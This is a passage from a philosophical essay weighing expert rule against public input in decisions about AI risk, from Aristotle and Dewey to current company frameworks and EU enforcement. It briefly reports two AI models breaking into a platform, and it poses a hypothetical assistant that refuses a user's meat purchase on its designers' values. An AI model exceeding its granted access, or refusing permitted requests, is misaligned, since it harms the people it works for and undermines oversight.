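# Knowledge of Affected Interests as an Objection to Expert Rule over AI Risk

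## Expert rule, AI risk and the saying about the shoe

Expert rule gives more, or all, of the power to decide to those judged to know more. Political philosophers also call it epistocracy, from the Greek word for knowledge. The idea goes back at least to Plato, who wanted philosophers to govern. People now also use it in arguments about artificial intelligence (AI), because a fairly small number of researchers and engineers understand systems that may change everyone's life, for better or much worse. Some people conclude that those specialists should make the decisions about AI's risks.

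An old objection to expert rule is that experts lack some of the knowledge their decisions require. They may know how something works without knowing how it affects the people who have to live with it, what danger those people would accept for what gain, or who would end up worse off. The American philosopher John Dewey gave the objection a well-known form in 1927, when he wrote that the person who wears the shoe knows where it pinches, even if the shoemaker is the better judge of how to fix it. The objection assumes only that ordinary people know something the experts need to know and don't, not that the public is wise.

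### How much power experts might hold

In the mildest form of expert influence, scientists advise elected politicians, who make the decisions. Most people wouldn't call this expert rule, though it comes close when the politicians can't tell good advice from bad.

A legislature can go further and hand a class of decisions to an independent agency, such as a central bank that sets interest rates or a regulator that licenses medicines. The agency's specialists decide within a mandate that elected people wrote and can rewrite. Experts would hold more power if they could veto what a parliament passed, or if their votes counted for more than other people's. In the most extreme form, of which Plato's ideal city is the standard example, experts hold all the power and nobody else can overrule them. According to the introduction to the 1912 English edition of Aristotle's *Politics*, Plato gave all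 power to a small group of philosopher guardians because he thought few people could have complete knowledge of the good.

Plato's guardians were supposed to know what is worth wanting, whereas an AI researcher knows how models behave and how to test them. Anyone who applies Plato's argument to an AI company must therefore also assume either that people who can build and test a model know which risks are worth running with it, or that this question is too minor to worry about.

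The degree of expert rule can also vary by question. A country could leave the testing of AI models entirely to specialists while its parliament decides how much danger is too much.

### Who decides about AI risk at the end of 2026

Some of the decisions are about whether a company should release a newly trained model to customers. Others are about danger thresholds, which are levels of ability, for instance at helping someone make a biological weapon, above which a model needs stronger safeguards or can't be released. Still others are about whether to delay development when safety work falls behind. All of these decisions depend on both test results and a judgment about how much benefit to give up for how much safety, and on whose behalf.

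AI companies mostly make these decisions themselves. Their main instrument is the safety framework, a document in which a company says which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a stated threshold. The company writes and can revise the framework, and it seldom commits to a figure for the probability of harm it will accept.

In September 2026 the US government endorsed this arrangement when President Donald Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed a White House accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that under the accord companies should set up four layers of control. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended. A separate internal team checks that those controls work, and an outside auditor or evaluator checks them again.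 An independent committee of the board receives the reports and makes sure the company fixes the problems they identify. The accord creates no new legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalized self-regulation with a vague reference to possible later laws.

All four layers are meant to check whether a company's safeguards work. None of them gives people a way to object that the company is accepting too much danger in the first place, or that it is keeping a useful product from sick people to avoid a remote danger.

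The European Union has gone further towards the independent agency. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive, has been able to evaluate AI models, restrict their access to the market and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Providers' duties had applied for a year before the Commission could enforce them, according to 高's *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), published by the Chinese business outlet Yicai. The Commission's AI Office can now also demand technical documents and order corrective measures.

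The office may be limited in how far it can use these powers. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). The office also depends on the companies for news of incidents. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Brando Benifei, who had steered the AI Act through the European Parliament, then complained that the EU had learned of the break-in from a company blog post.

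Part of the European system does give affected people, meaning everyone whose life a decision about AI may make better or worse, a way to report problems. 高 reports that any person or organisation may file a complaint about a suspected breach of the rules the AI Office is responsible for. People can therefore report where the shoe pinches, but only if the pinch is also a violation. Anyone who thinks the rules permit too much has to go to a legislator.

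The clearest recent example of a decision about AI risk came from inside a company. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that pretraining of its next model, the first and largest stage of training, would be delayed by at least six weeks, from November to January. The announcement, reproduced by StanislavKrym (2026) in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, begins "We recently decided", where "we" means the company. Anthropic wanted better security around the model and better alignment, the match between a model's behaviour and human intentions. No incident had forced the delay. Anthropic will extend it if the company is still not satisfied in January, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026).

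Security engineers can judge whether thieves could copy the model's files, but choosing a delay of six weeks rather than none or a year is a different kind of decision. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects a full stop as "both infeasible and undesirable". His reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that AI will bring great benefits, and that it is possible to build it safely. The last is largely a technical claim. The first two involve weighing political and human goods against danger, for people in every country, and a background in machine learning gives nobody special authority to do that.

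Amodei proposes legislation that would require testing by government agencies or organisations they license, and create a power to block the training or release of models whose abilities have outrun their safeguards. This would move the decision from the company to an agency, but leave open who tells the agency what counts as safe enough.

### What can be said for leaving it to experts

The case for expert rule over AI risk starts from the fact that many of the questions have answers that most people can't find. One is whether a given model would help a novice make a weapon. Another is whether developers might lose control of a model, which, Amodei writes, depends on how carefully they train it and how well they can look inside it. A voter or member of parliament who gets such questions wrong may bring disaster on people who had no part in the mistake, and those people have as good a complaint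 against ignorant rule as anyone has against expert rule.

The speed of AI development strengthens the case for expert rule, because a model may be obsolete by the time a legislature has held hearings on it. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. He points out that in four years AI models went from struggling with a single line of code to writing most of the code at major AI companies. According to ABC News, the evaluation group METR estimated in late 2026 that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier.

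The experts also have some personal knowledge of the lives they affect. Amodei (2026), for example, knows from experience the harm that delays in medicine can do. Explaining in *We Must Pace the Frontier* why he wants AI's benefits soon, he mentions that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and that he himself survived an early cancer that doctors could not have treated fifty years ago.

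I don't think these considerations are weak, and a defender of expert rule might add that nobody objects to leaving drug doses to pharmacologists. But the speed argument supports less than people sometimes claim. A slow legislature can decide in advance how much risk it will tolerate and let fast specialists apply the limit, much as it gives a central bank an inflation target. The passage about Amodei's father can also support either side, because Amodei learned what he knows there as a son and a patient, and people who fear other losses know other things.

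### Aristotle's house and his feast

The idea behind the saying about the shoe is much older than Dewey. In Book III, chapter 11 of the *Politics*, Aristotle asks whether the many or the few best should hold supreme power in a state, and he gives two reasons for trusting the many with some power. Later writers often conflate the two.

Aristotle's first reason is that ordinary people can pool their judgment. Each has some share of virtue and good sense, and together they may judge better than a few good men, just as a feast to which many contribute can be better than a dinner that one person pays for. Some understand one part of a piece of music and some another, and among them they understand the whole. He doubts that this holds for every body of people.

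He then considers the expert's objection that only a physician can properly judge a physician's work, so it seems that those who know geometry should choose the geometrician, and those who know government should choose and examine the magistrates. He repeats the pooling answer and adds that in some arts the maker is not the only judge, or the best one. The person who lives in a house judges it better than the builder, a pilot judges a rudder better than the carpenter who made it, and the guests at a feast judge the food better than the cook.

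The second answer doesn't depend on numbers, because a single householder can tell that the roof leaks even if ten thousand people who have never been inside can't. So evidence that crowds judge badly, or that their errors fail to cancel out, doesn't count against it. But it covers only arts whose products people can judge without possessing the art, and Aristotle does not show that government is one of them. One of his users, the pilot, is also an expert, though in steering instead of carpentry. He is qualified to judge a rudder because he uses one, which takes a good deal of skill.

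Aristotle draws a limited conclusion. He would let the people elect magistrates and call them to account, but not hold the great offices singly. By "the people" he also means far fewer than everyone who lives in the state. The introduction to the 1912 edition notes that his citizens had to be men of leisure, which excluded artisans and slaves, although the state could not exist without their work. Taken literally, the argument from use would have given them a hearing too.

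### Lippmann's spectator and Dewey's reply

A house has one householder, but by the 1920s a modern state regulated railways, tariffs and banks, and citizens who lived with the results might have no idea where they came from. The American journalist Walter Lippmann (1925) addresses this problem in *The Phantom Public*, comparing the private citizen to a deaf spectator in the back row who can't quite stay awake. He reports that 723,000 of the 1.4 million people who could have voted in Chicago's 1923 mayoral election did so. Researchers interviewed thousands of those who stayed away, and about a quarter said they were wholly uninterested.

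Lippmann argues that democratic theory asks for an "omnicompetent" citizen who has a sound opinion on every public question. He says no such person exists, because people have to earn a living and can't keep up with issues as unrelated as the Brooklyn subways and the Manchurian Railway. In his view, the public can only support or oppose the people who actually govern, now and then, when something has gone wrong.

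Lippmann doubts experts as well as the public, although his argument is often read as a plea for government by experts and supplies some of the best support for it. He says he has met nobody, "from a President of the United States to a professor of political science", who comes near the ideal of the omnicompetent citizen, and he thinks no one can see modern society as a whole. He distinguishes insiders, who know a particular matter because they deal with it, from everybody else. An AI engineer is an insider on model training but an outsider on nursing or farm credit.

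Lippmann even supplies a premise for the other side. In a story he borrows from Darwin, old ladies keep cats, which eat the field mice that prey on bumblebees, so the bees survive to fertilize the clover that feeds the cattle. This order is excellent for people who eat beef but not for field mice. Lippmann says people call an order good when it suits their needs and habits, and he knows of no principle from which anyone could deduce the right price of wheat for both farmers and manufacturers. If he is right, experts cannot deduce the right answer from the facts either. The Chicago figures are evidence about time and interest, but little evidence of whether the people who stayed at home knew what was hurting them.

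Dewey answered two years later in *The Public and Its Problems*. He accepts that majority rule by itself is as foolish as its critics say, and that technical inquiry is work for experts. But he thinks expert rule fails as a remedy, and one of his reasons is practical. If the masses are as ignorant, jealous and unstable as advocates of expert rule suppose, they will hardly submit quietly to intellectuals. The experts would have to ally with either big economic interests or the masses themselves, who would want a share of power in return.

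Dewey's next reason concerns the division of labour. He argues that expertise comes most easily in technical matters, and that technical work presupposes that somebody has already settled the general policy well. In his shoe example, the wearer "knows best that it pinches and where it pinches", though the shoemaker may still be the best judge of the remedy. Dewey values voting and majority rule largely because they force discussion, which reveals needs and troubles that officials would otherwise miss.

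Dewey concedes a lot by leaving the remedy to the shoemaker. People who lose their work to an AI system know what the loss does to them, but they don't necessarily know whether slower release, retraining or cash would help most. Dewey requires only that the public be able to judge how knowledge supplied by others bears on common concerns. He takes back part of the concession a little later, however, when he says that experts show their skill in finding and publishing facts, not in framing or carrying out policy. The two statements are consistent if a remedy means fixing a known harm, while policy includes deciding whose harm to address and what to give up to do so.

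The wearer knows where the shoe pinches from wearing it, and Aristotle's householder judges the house from living in it. The saying therefore fits decisions about AI products in daily use better than it fits decisions about a danger threshold, which may apply to a model nobody has trained yet and guard against a disaster nobody has experienced. In the second case, people have no experience of the harm to report. They can still say what they have to lose and how they would weigh it against what they might gain, but this knowledge is less certain than a wearer's knowledge that a shoe hurts.

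Dewey adds to Aristotle an account of how experts get worse. He argues that as they become a specialized class, they are cut off from the needs they are supposed to serve and end up with "private interests and private knowledge". He describes this as a matter of degree in one place and as inevitable in another. He offers no evidence that it is inevitable, and a doctor who sees patients every day looks like a counterexample.

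The milder version has some support in the AI industry. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, calls AI safety "a very small world" and examines Amodei's plan to place outside evaluators inside the companies. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. Karpf expects that an evaluator who does similar work alongside its staff for a fifth of the pay will eventually apply for one of those jobs, and that one who earns the same will depend on money from the company's backers. He wants government enforcement instead. His objection is mostly about motive, however, and could be met by giving evaluators better protection. Dewey's objection would remain, because even a fully independent evaluator may know nothing about the people the model will affect.

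Dewey's requirement has two parts. He says that the masses must have the chance to inform the experts of their needs, or else government by experts will be an oligarchy run for the few. He also says that they must be able to do this in ways that force the specialists to take account of those needs. A good survey might meet the first demand, but the second requires people to have enough power over the specialists that the specialists face consequences for ignoring them.

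## What the argument claims, in three versions

Dewey's two demands belong to a longer argument against expert rule. Applied to AI risk, it has four premises:

1. A good decision about AI risk depends on how the options affect people's interests.
2. Affected people know things about those interests that experts do not.
3. This knowledge reaches the decision reliably only if affected people share power over it.
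4. The experts' technical advantage does not make up for the loss.

The argument's conclusion is that expert rule leads to worse decisions than shared power does. The argument is about people's interests, meaning what in fact makes their lives go better, and not their preferences, meaning what they want. These can differ, as when someone wants a product that harms them.

Few people would deny premise 1. In *On Democracy*, the political scientist Robert Dahl (1998) repeats the adage that experts should be "on tap, not on top". He points out that nearly every important policy trades one good end against another, and that evidence alone can't determine how much of one to give up for the other. A physician may know far better than her patient how an illness will develop and how to treat it, but the patient still decides whether to have the treatment.

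A defender of expert rule can accept premises 1 and 2 and reply that the experts should simply ask people about their lives. Premise 3 is that asking is not enough, and the argument's political force depends mostly on this premise. Premise 4 is a comparison, because shared power brings both people's knowledge and their mistakes about viruses and software into the decision. The argument succeeds only if the experts' ignorance does more damage than the public's.

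"Share power" in premise 3 could mean having a vote, having a place in the discussion, or being able to remove whoever decides. Philosophers have defended each for a different reason, and an example helps show how much they differ. Suppose a company has trained a model that greatly speeds up the search for new drugs and would also help a person with a little laboratory training make a dangerous virus. The company could release the model to everyone, release it only to hospitals and laboratories it has checked, or hold it back until it has better safeguards. Specialists can estimate how much the model would help a chemist or a terrorist, but the decision also depends on what the drugs would mean to people who are ill now and what an outbreak would do to everybody.

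### A vote, because each person judges best

The best judge principle holds that each person judges their own interests better than anyone else does. If it is true, anyone who decides for other people understands their interests less well than they do. Giving each of them a vote brings their better understanding into the decision.

How much the best-judge principle supports the objection depends on what people are supposed to be the best judges of. *Liberalism and the best-judge principle* (Goodin 2010) distinguishes four versions of the principle, which differ over whether it concerns what people want now, what they will want later or what they would want in other circumstances. Libertarians take people's present preferences at face value. Utilitarians also respect preferences, but they look for grounds to override some present ones in the person's other preferences. If what counts is what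 I would want with a better understanding of AI, an expert may claim to know that better than I do, and the principle then doesn't protect my vote.

Judging one's own interests is also different from helping to govern. Dahl presumes that adults should judge what is good for them unless somebody makes a highly convincing case to the contrary. He treats whether most adults are competent to take part in governing as a further question, and answers it partly with history rather than by repeating that they know their own interests. Women, slaves, poor people and manual workers who had no vote were badly protected against exploitation, even in countries that were otherwise largely democratic. This argument holds even if people are sometimes wrong about their own good, as Dahl admits they are, whereas such errors are a bigger problem for the best judge principle.

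In the example, the best judge principle would support a referendum on the three options. A woman with a cancer that no drug can treat knows better than any engineer what a few more years would mean to her. A healthy man with small children knows what he would fear in an outbreak. But each of them would need the specialists' estimates to tell which option serves their interests. They are better placed to vote on how much danger is worth accepting for new medicines than on this particular model.

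A referendum would also count everyone equally, however much they had at stake. If only a few thousand people have the cancer, millions of mildly worried voters could keep the drug from them. Even if each voter judged their own interests perfectly, the result could be bad for people's interests taken together.

### A place in the discussion, because others have to ask

The political theorist Udit Bhatia, in *Rethinking the Epistemic Case against Epistocracy*, argues that opponents of expert rule don't need the best judge principle. He replaces it with the necessary interlocutor principle, the idea that others may judge our interests better than we do, but only if they deliberate with us about them. This is a weaker claim about our self-knowledge, but it sets a demanding standard for decision-makers, who must discuss our interests with us fairly exhaustively and test their judgments against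 what we say.

Bhatia's first reason is that people know some of their circumstances better than outsiders do. Someone who claims welfare benefits from a corrupt office learns how it works by dealing with it, while richer people may never see it. A well-off white student and a poor student from an ethnic minority may also experience the same university differently. Decision-makers can't learn these things once and for all, because circumstances change and the people living in them notice new injustices first.

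Bhatia's other reason is that people have better access to their own anxieties, emotions and attitudes. He argues that these can help determine what is good for a person, though it isn't obvious that what is good for someone depends on how they feel about it. Drawing on the philosopher Joseph Raz, he argues that reasons often leave several choices open, and that caring about one can then settle the matter. Attitudes can also decide whether a plan works. A patient who is frightened of intravenous drips may avoid a treatment that would have cured him, and a doctor who had talked to him first might have chosen another.

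Whoever decides about the drug model would therefore have to talk with patients, nurses and people who would be especially vulnerable in an outbreak. Patients might explain that the hospitals likely to get access are all in big cities, several hours from where they live. Nurses might report that many people would refuse a vaccine if they knew the same model could design the disease. Neither fact would appear in a test of the model's abilities, and either could change which option is best. After hearing from them, the experts could still choose an option that most of these people opposed.

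So far the principle is compatible with expert rule, because experts could deliberate with everyone and still make the final decision themselves. John Stuart Mill, the nineteenth-century English philosopher, took a similar view of voting, holding that people who could not read should have no vote but should still take part in public discussion and influence voters. Bhatia disagrees and describes two ways that losing the vote would damage the discussion.

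One is a loss of incentive. A politician who wants to win must persuade people who have votes, and in trying she is likely to hear what they say about their interests. People without votes are easier to overlook, even for someone who means well. Bhatia adds that privileged people already tend to avoid uncomfortable facts about those worse off. But he admits that the incentive works only where a group can affect an election's outcome, so he doesn't rest his case on it.

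Bhatia puts more weight on what he calls the devaluation effect. A state that takes the vote from people because they fail a test of political knowledge has publicly labelled them incompetent, and others will take what they say less seriously. The label is also inaccurate. He imagines a man called Miller who knows a great deal about his own economic interests and could help to shape tax policy, but who fails the test because he can't describe the structure of government. Miller's economic knowledge is useful even if he doesn't know what a legislature does, unlike a learner driver's ability to brake, which is no use if the learner can't steer. Some people in Miller's position may come to doubt things they are right about, or stop speaking up. Others may start to dismiss good criticism along with bad.

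This seems plausible, but it is mostly a prediction. Bhatia supports it with psychological research on prejudice and stigma, but nobody has studied how people in a modern state treat neighbours who have failed a voting test. His argument is also about who may vote in national elections. He sets aside how much authority specialists should have over particular issues such as climate change, and AI risk is one of those issues. When an AI company or agency decides on a release, nobody fails an exam or loses the right to vote. The loss of incentive carries over fairly well, since a company that needs nobody's approval has less reason to seek anyone out. The devaluation effect carries over less well, although people who say the public can't understand AI are informally applying a similar label.

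Bhatia doesn't try to establish premise 4. He acknowledges that a defender of expert rule may say competent people deliberate better among themselves, even with their blind spots, than in a group that includes less competent people. He relies for his reply on the political theorist Hélène Landemore, who argues that variety in how people think matters more to a group's decisions than its members' individual ability.

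### The power to remove rulers, because knowing isn't caring

Experts might know exactly how a decision would affect people and still have too little reason to act on that knowledge. Mill (1861), in *Considerations on Representative Government*, argues that a person's interests are secure only if that person can stand up for them and is in the habit of doing so. His argument doesn't assume that rulers are selfish, and he thought the British ruling classes sincerely wanted to help working people and made real sacrifices for them. Yet he doubted that Parliament ever looked at a question "with the eyes of a working man". He thought almost every leading member was sure that employers were wholly in the right about strikes, and that anyone who had studied the subject knew this was wrong.

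Mill makes two complaints here. The first is that without "natural defenders", the interests of people who have no share in power are likely to go unnoticed, which is a point about attention and motive. The second is that when rulers do notice these interests, they see them differently from the people concerned. This is a point about knowledge and comes close to Bhatia's. Mill claims only that the workers' view is "sometimes quite as near" the truth as the rulers' view, which is enough to make it worth hearing.

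Finlay Malcolm, in *Epistocracy and Public Interests*, separates out the part about motive and calls it the Interests Argument. Its first premise is that under universal suffrage almost all groups have the right to vote. The second is that a group's right to vote gives rulers a significant motive to consider its interests. It follows that universal suffrage gives rulers such a motive for almost every group. The second premise holds because voters can remove rulers from power, which Malcolm calls the Depowering Reason. He claims that a ruler whom nobody can vote out lacks this motive altogether, but not that the motive always prevails in rulers who have it, since they have to balance one group's interests against others.

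As historical evidence, Malcolm points to the slow improvement in British women's legal position after they gained the vote in 1918 and 1928. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Democracy* cites research finding that African Americans secured many more public benefits after regaining the vote in 1965. These cases fit the argument but don't prove it, because many other things changed in both countries over those years. Malcolm's most precise evidence concerns a flood along the river Elbe before the German election of 2002. The government sent 45,000 soldiers and large sums of money to the area. Bechtel and Hainmueller found that this raised the governing Social Democrats' vote share there by about seven percentage points, and that a quarter of the gain lasted until the 2005 election.

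The flood also shows a limit of the argument when it is applied to AI risk. Voters rewarded help that arrived after a disaster they could see, while most AI safety policy tries to prevent disasters that may never come. Malcolm discusses findings by the political scientists Christopher Achen and Larry Bartels that voters punish governments for things governments can't control, even shark attacks, and judge the economy mainly by the last months before an election. He replies that voters still recognise large harms and benefits, such as whether women have the same rights at work as men. That reply is convincing for harms people live with, but a badly chosen danger threshold may hurt nobody for years.

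Malcolm goes on to ask which kinds of expert rule would preserve the motive. He tests six:

| Form of expert rule | How it works | Does it keep the motive? |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Guardians | A trained class governs without elections, as in Plato | No. Citizens can't vote the guardians out |
| (b) One vote for life | People choose a wise leader who then stays in office, as the heads of Ashanti lineages in Ghana did | No. There is no later vote to fear |
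| (c) Restricted suffrage | Only people who meet an educational standard may vote | No. Rulers can neglect everyone else |
| (d) Plural voting | Everyone has a vote, and people with more knowledge have extra ones | No. Extra votes dilute the power of people with only one |
| (e) Lottery with training | A random sample of citizens studies the issues and then votes | Yes. The sample contains the same mix of groups as the country |
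| (f) Adjusted voting | Everyone votes, and officials work out how people would have voted with more political knowledge | Yes. Parties still lose if they neglect a group's interests |

Mill proposed both (c) and (d), so he didn't fully follow his own argument. He wanted to deny the vote to people who could not read, write and do arithmetic, and to give extra votes to bankers, manufacturers and university graduates. How badly plural voting fails depends on how many people get extra votes. If 5% of people had a second vote, rulers would still have to care about the rest, but if half the population had one, the others would count for much less.

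The lottery in (e) comes from the political theorist Claudio López-Guerra, and the adjusted vote in (f) from Jason Brennan, a prominent defender of epistocracy. Under Brennan's scheme, citizens rank the candidates, take a test of basic political knowledge and give anonymous details such as income and ethnicity. Statisticians then estimate how the public would have ranked the candidates if it had been fully informed. Malcolm passes both schemes with reservations. Somebody could slant the training in (e) or rig the test in (f), and keeping the motive doesn't by itself justify either scheme.

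Malcolm may judge the adjusted vote too favorably. If the statisticians misread what a group needs, the group can't correct them by voting, because the statisticians will adjust those votes too. They also know people only through the data they collect. The woman with untreatable cancer might appear in that data as a retired teacher on a middling income, and they would assume she wants what well-informed retired teachers tend to want. Parties would have a motive to serve her estimated interests, but nobody would have to talk to her. So an arrangement can satisfy the argument from motive and still fail Bhatia's principle.

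For the release of the drug model, the argument from motive requires that the people affected be able to remove whoever decides, but not that there be a referendum or a consultation. They can't dismiss the head of an AI company, whose board and investors may have quite different interests. If a public agency decided instead, they could at least vote out the government that supervises it. But an official who approves a model that causes an outbreak can expect voters to be furious, while one who blocks a cure may never hear from the people it would have saved, because they don't know it would have existed. Officials who fear elections might therefore be too cautious about this model, and dismissing an official who wasn't cautious enough wouldn't help the people who had already died.

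### Whether unequal power is wrong in itself

All three versions are instrumental, meaning they judge an arrangement by the quality of the decisions it produces. Many opponents of expert rule object to it on other grounds. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Niko Kolodny holds that people can't relate as social equals if some have more power than others over the use of force. On this view, unequal political power is objectionable even when those who hold it decide well.

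The argument in four premises would fail against a panel of AI experts who somehow knew everyone's interests perfectly and always acted on them, because premise 2 would be false. The argument from motive would fail too, because there would be no neglect to prevent. Kolodny's objection to unequal power would still apply. Conversely, someone who sees nothing wrong with unequal power as such can still think that real experts miss too much to be left in charge. David Estlund, the philosopher who coined the word "epistocracy", warns against assuming that the appeal to equality defeats the case for expert rule. If experts would govern much better, a believer in equal power has to say how much worse a government they would accept for the sake of equality.

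Viehoff (2016), in *Authority and Expertise*, offers another objection that doesn't depend on experts being ignorant of people's lives. He argues that an expert's knowledge gives me a duty to obey only if I can identify the expert more reliably than I can work out for myself what to do. I can identify a good shoemaker, because I can judge whether shoes fit without being able to make them. But political decisions settle what people ought to do all things considered, so they call for moral expertise, and I can judge a moral expert's record only by my own moral views. People with deep moral disagreements will therefore pick different experts, and no expert will have authority over them all.

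Viehoff's argument leaves technical experts with a good deal of authority. In his example, a passenger has a heart attack on a plane and a doctor tells another passenger how to revive him. The second passenger ought to obey, though the doctor may have no special insight into whether people have a duty to save lives. The same reasoning supports letting specialists apply a danger limit that a legislature has set.

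### "People know best" in AI alignment

Some researchers already use a form of the best judge principle to argue about how AI systems should behave. In *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects*, Steingrüber and Baum (2025) divide AI alignment into the technical problem of how to make a system follow certain rules and the normative problem of what those rules should be. An epistocratic approach leaves the choice of rules to moral theories and people with expertise in them, while a democratic approach leaves it to the people the system will affect. The experts here are closer to ethicists than to engineers. If ethicists don't know enough about what is good for other people, engineers can hardly claim that their training teaches them more.

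One argument Steingrüber and Baum consider for the democratic approach is that people know what is good for them best, or at least better than the experts and their theories do, so they will be better off if they help choose the rules. They don't reject this argument, but they think its defenders have more to show. Defenders have to specify whether people are typically better off when they have a say, or only would be in a particular case. The narrower claim is easier to prove but supports less. Either way, they need evidence that people would be better off. Experts plausibly have biases that hurt certain groups, but someone has to estimate how large that risk is and show that a democratic procedure avoids it.

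Defenders must also respond to cases in which people seem to vote against their own interests. Steingrüber and Baum give Brexit and the climate crisis as examples. Defenders must then show that experts couldn't get the same benefits in some other way, which is premise 3.

Steingrüber and Baum discuss coercion separately, as a non-instrumental argument. If an AI assistant refuses to buy meat because its designers disapprove of it, the designers may seem to be forcing their values on the user. Steingrüber and Baum reply that this is coercion only if the user has no easy alternative, such as another assistant or a trip to the shop. If so, a choice of differently aligned systems would remove much of the problem, even if experts wrote all the rules. But that choice wouldn't protect people from the danger in the drug model, because nobody can escape an outbreak by choosing a different company's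 product.

They conclude that neither approach may be enough alone and suggest mixing the two. Choosing a rule involves identifying the reasons that bear on a case, judging how strong each one is and combining them into a verdict. Different people could do different parts of this. For instance, the public might name the reasons, and experts might add any it had missed. For the drug model, the patients could then make sure that the list included the distance to the nearest approved hospital. But if the experts did all the weighing, they could still give that distance almost no weight, and the patients could not stop them.

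## Whether people know their own interests

Premise 2 is that affected people know things about their interests that experts don't. Dewey's saying covers only part of what a wearer might know about his shoe. He might know that it hurts, what makes it hurt and what would stop it hurting. He might also know how much the pain matters to him compared with other things, such as keeping his feet dry, and how he will feel about the shoe in a year, when the leather may have softened.

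The argument only requires people to know that something hurts them and how much that matters to them. The wearer of a shoe has to know both, since nobody could learn either by measuring the shoe. He doesn't need to know the cause or the cure. Dewey left the cure to the shoemaker, and finding the cause is usually the same kind of work.

Whether people know how they will feel later matters mainly for decisions about danger thresholds, where they have to predict how a decision would affect them. Premise 2 requires only that they know something relevant that the experts don't, so their predictions needn't be perfect.

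### A pinch that nobody can trace

In November 2026 the US had about 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than it would have had if the growth of 2005 to 2019 had continued. Irwin and Brown (2026), in *1m+ missing jobs*, take the figure from the Burning Glass Institute, which studies the labour market, and a group called RAISE US. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The shortfall is mostly due to employers hiring fewer people rather than laying workers off. AI may be one reason, but the researchers say that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may also have contributed.

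A graduate who sends out eighty applications and gets no replies knows that she has no job and can't pay her rent. She doesn't know whether the companies hired other people, bought AI systems instead of hiring, or stopped expanding because borrowing had become expensive. She may well blame herself. Asking her would not reveal the cause, because it lies in company budgets she can't see.

Researchers can look for the cause in data she doesn't have, though they have been slow to find it. According to Axios' *The jobs crisis is bigger than AI* (2025), the Budget Lab at Yale saw no discernible disruption to the wider labour market in the 33 months after ChatGPT came out. Job seekers were already struggling by then, especially those looking for a first job, but Axios blamed mainly weak demand, inflation and restructuring. *Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper published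 eleven months later, found that employment among new graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI had initially fallen by 5 percentage points and their earnings by 13%, partly because they had moved into lower-paying sectors.

Experts also disagree about how many jobs are missing. Levanon, in *Three Million Missing Jobs*, extended the 1.9% annual growth of a group of white-collar industries between 2015 and 2019 to 2026 and found employment about 3 million below that trend. He thinks a generous correction would still leave a gap of 2 million. Extending a trend can show that jobs are missing but not why. Comparing parts of the economy where companies use AI a lot with parts where they don't gives better evidence about its effect. Irwin and Brown report that in industries with widespread AI use, the share of job advertisements for beginners was 3% to 8% below its 2021–2026 average in the year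 to June 2026, but that it hardly changed across the whole economy.

The job seekers of 2025 were therefore right that something was wrong, but if they had blamed AI, they would have been guessing. No individual job seeker could have felt a shortfall of 1.5 million jobs, which can be seen only by adding up the figures.

The graduate can help by saying what the missing job means to her. Irwin and Brown cite Gene Sperling, who advised three US presidents on the economy and wants governments to maintain full employment rather than rely on cash payments to people who lose work. An economist can estimate how a late start affects someone's later pay. But whether a monthly payment would make up for the missing job also depends on what she wanted from the job besides money, which she knows better than the economist does.

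### Voting for the wrong remedy

People who are wrong about causes can vote for policies that hurt them. *Is Epistocracy Irrational?* (Gibbons, 2022) describes how many voters, not knowing who passed a law or what a candidate would do in office, may support a harmful policy by mistake, and politicians who want to win will adopt it. The US estate tax is a well-known example. The political scientist Larry Bartels reported in 2005 that nearly 70% of Americans in a 2002 survey wanted to abolish it, although only about one estate in fifty had to pay it. Most of these people would have saved nothing, and some might have lost public services.

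Defenders of premise 2 can reply that opponents of the tax may have thought it unfair, in which case they weren't trying to serve their own interests. Others may have believed that they would have to pay it, and so been wrong about how the tax worked but not about whether they wanted to leave money to their children. A vote depends on both what the voter thinks matters and what they think the policy will do, so a bad vote doesn't show that the voter misjudged what mattered.

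However, this reply supports giving affected people a place in the discussion more strongly than it supports holding a referendum on every AI model. If people vote directly on policies, their mistakes about cause and effect count as much as their knowledge of their own lives.

Some critics of expert rule argue that better-informed people make worse mistakes. In experiments that Gibbons discusses, the political scientists Milton Lodge and Charles Taber gave participants a seventeen-question quiz about politics and split the group at the median score. The upper half were more likely to look for arguments that supported their side, and spent more effort attacking arguments that didn't. Gibbons replies that people can score above the median on such a quiz without being experts, so the results may not apply to a small council of highly trained specialists. That seems right, but the experiments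 don't show that specialists are free of this bias.

Gibbons also disputes how much ordinary people's knowledge is worth. In *On Epistocracy's Epistemic Problem* (2022), he answers the philosopher María Pía Méndez, who argues that a well-informed elite wouldn't know how less-informed citizens want policies carried out. He says that carrying out a policy well takes a lot of factual knowledge, which these citizens lack. He adds that even if they have learned something useful from their own lives, experts may bring larger gains.

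His point about gains is fair, and it belongs to premise 4. But he underrates what people learn from their own lives. A retraining course could teach skills that employers badly want and still fail because it meets on weekday mornings, when the people who need it are working in shops. Economists who know far more than these people about the labour market may not know about this scheduling conflict.

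### How people will feel later

The graduate may know that she wants a job more than a payment, but it is harder to predict whether she would still mind not having a job after five years of payments. Psychologists call such predictions affective forecasts and have found many errors in them.

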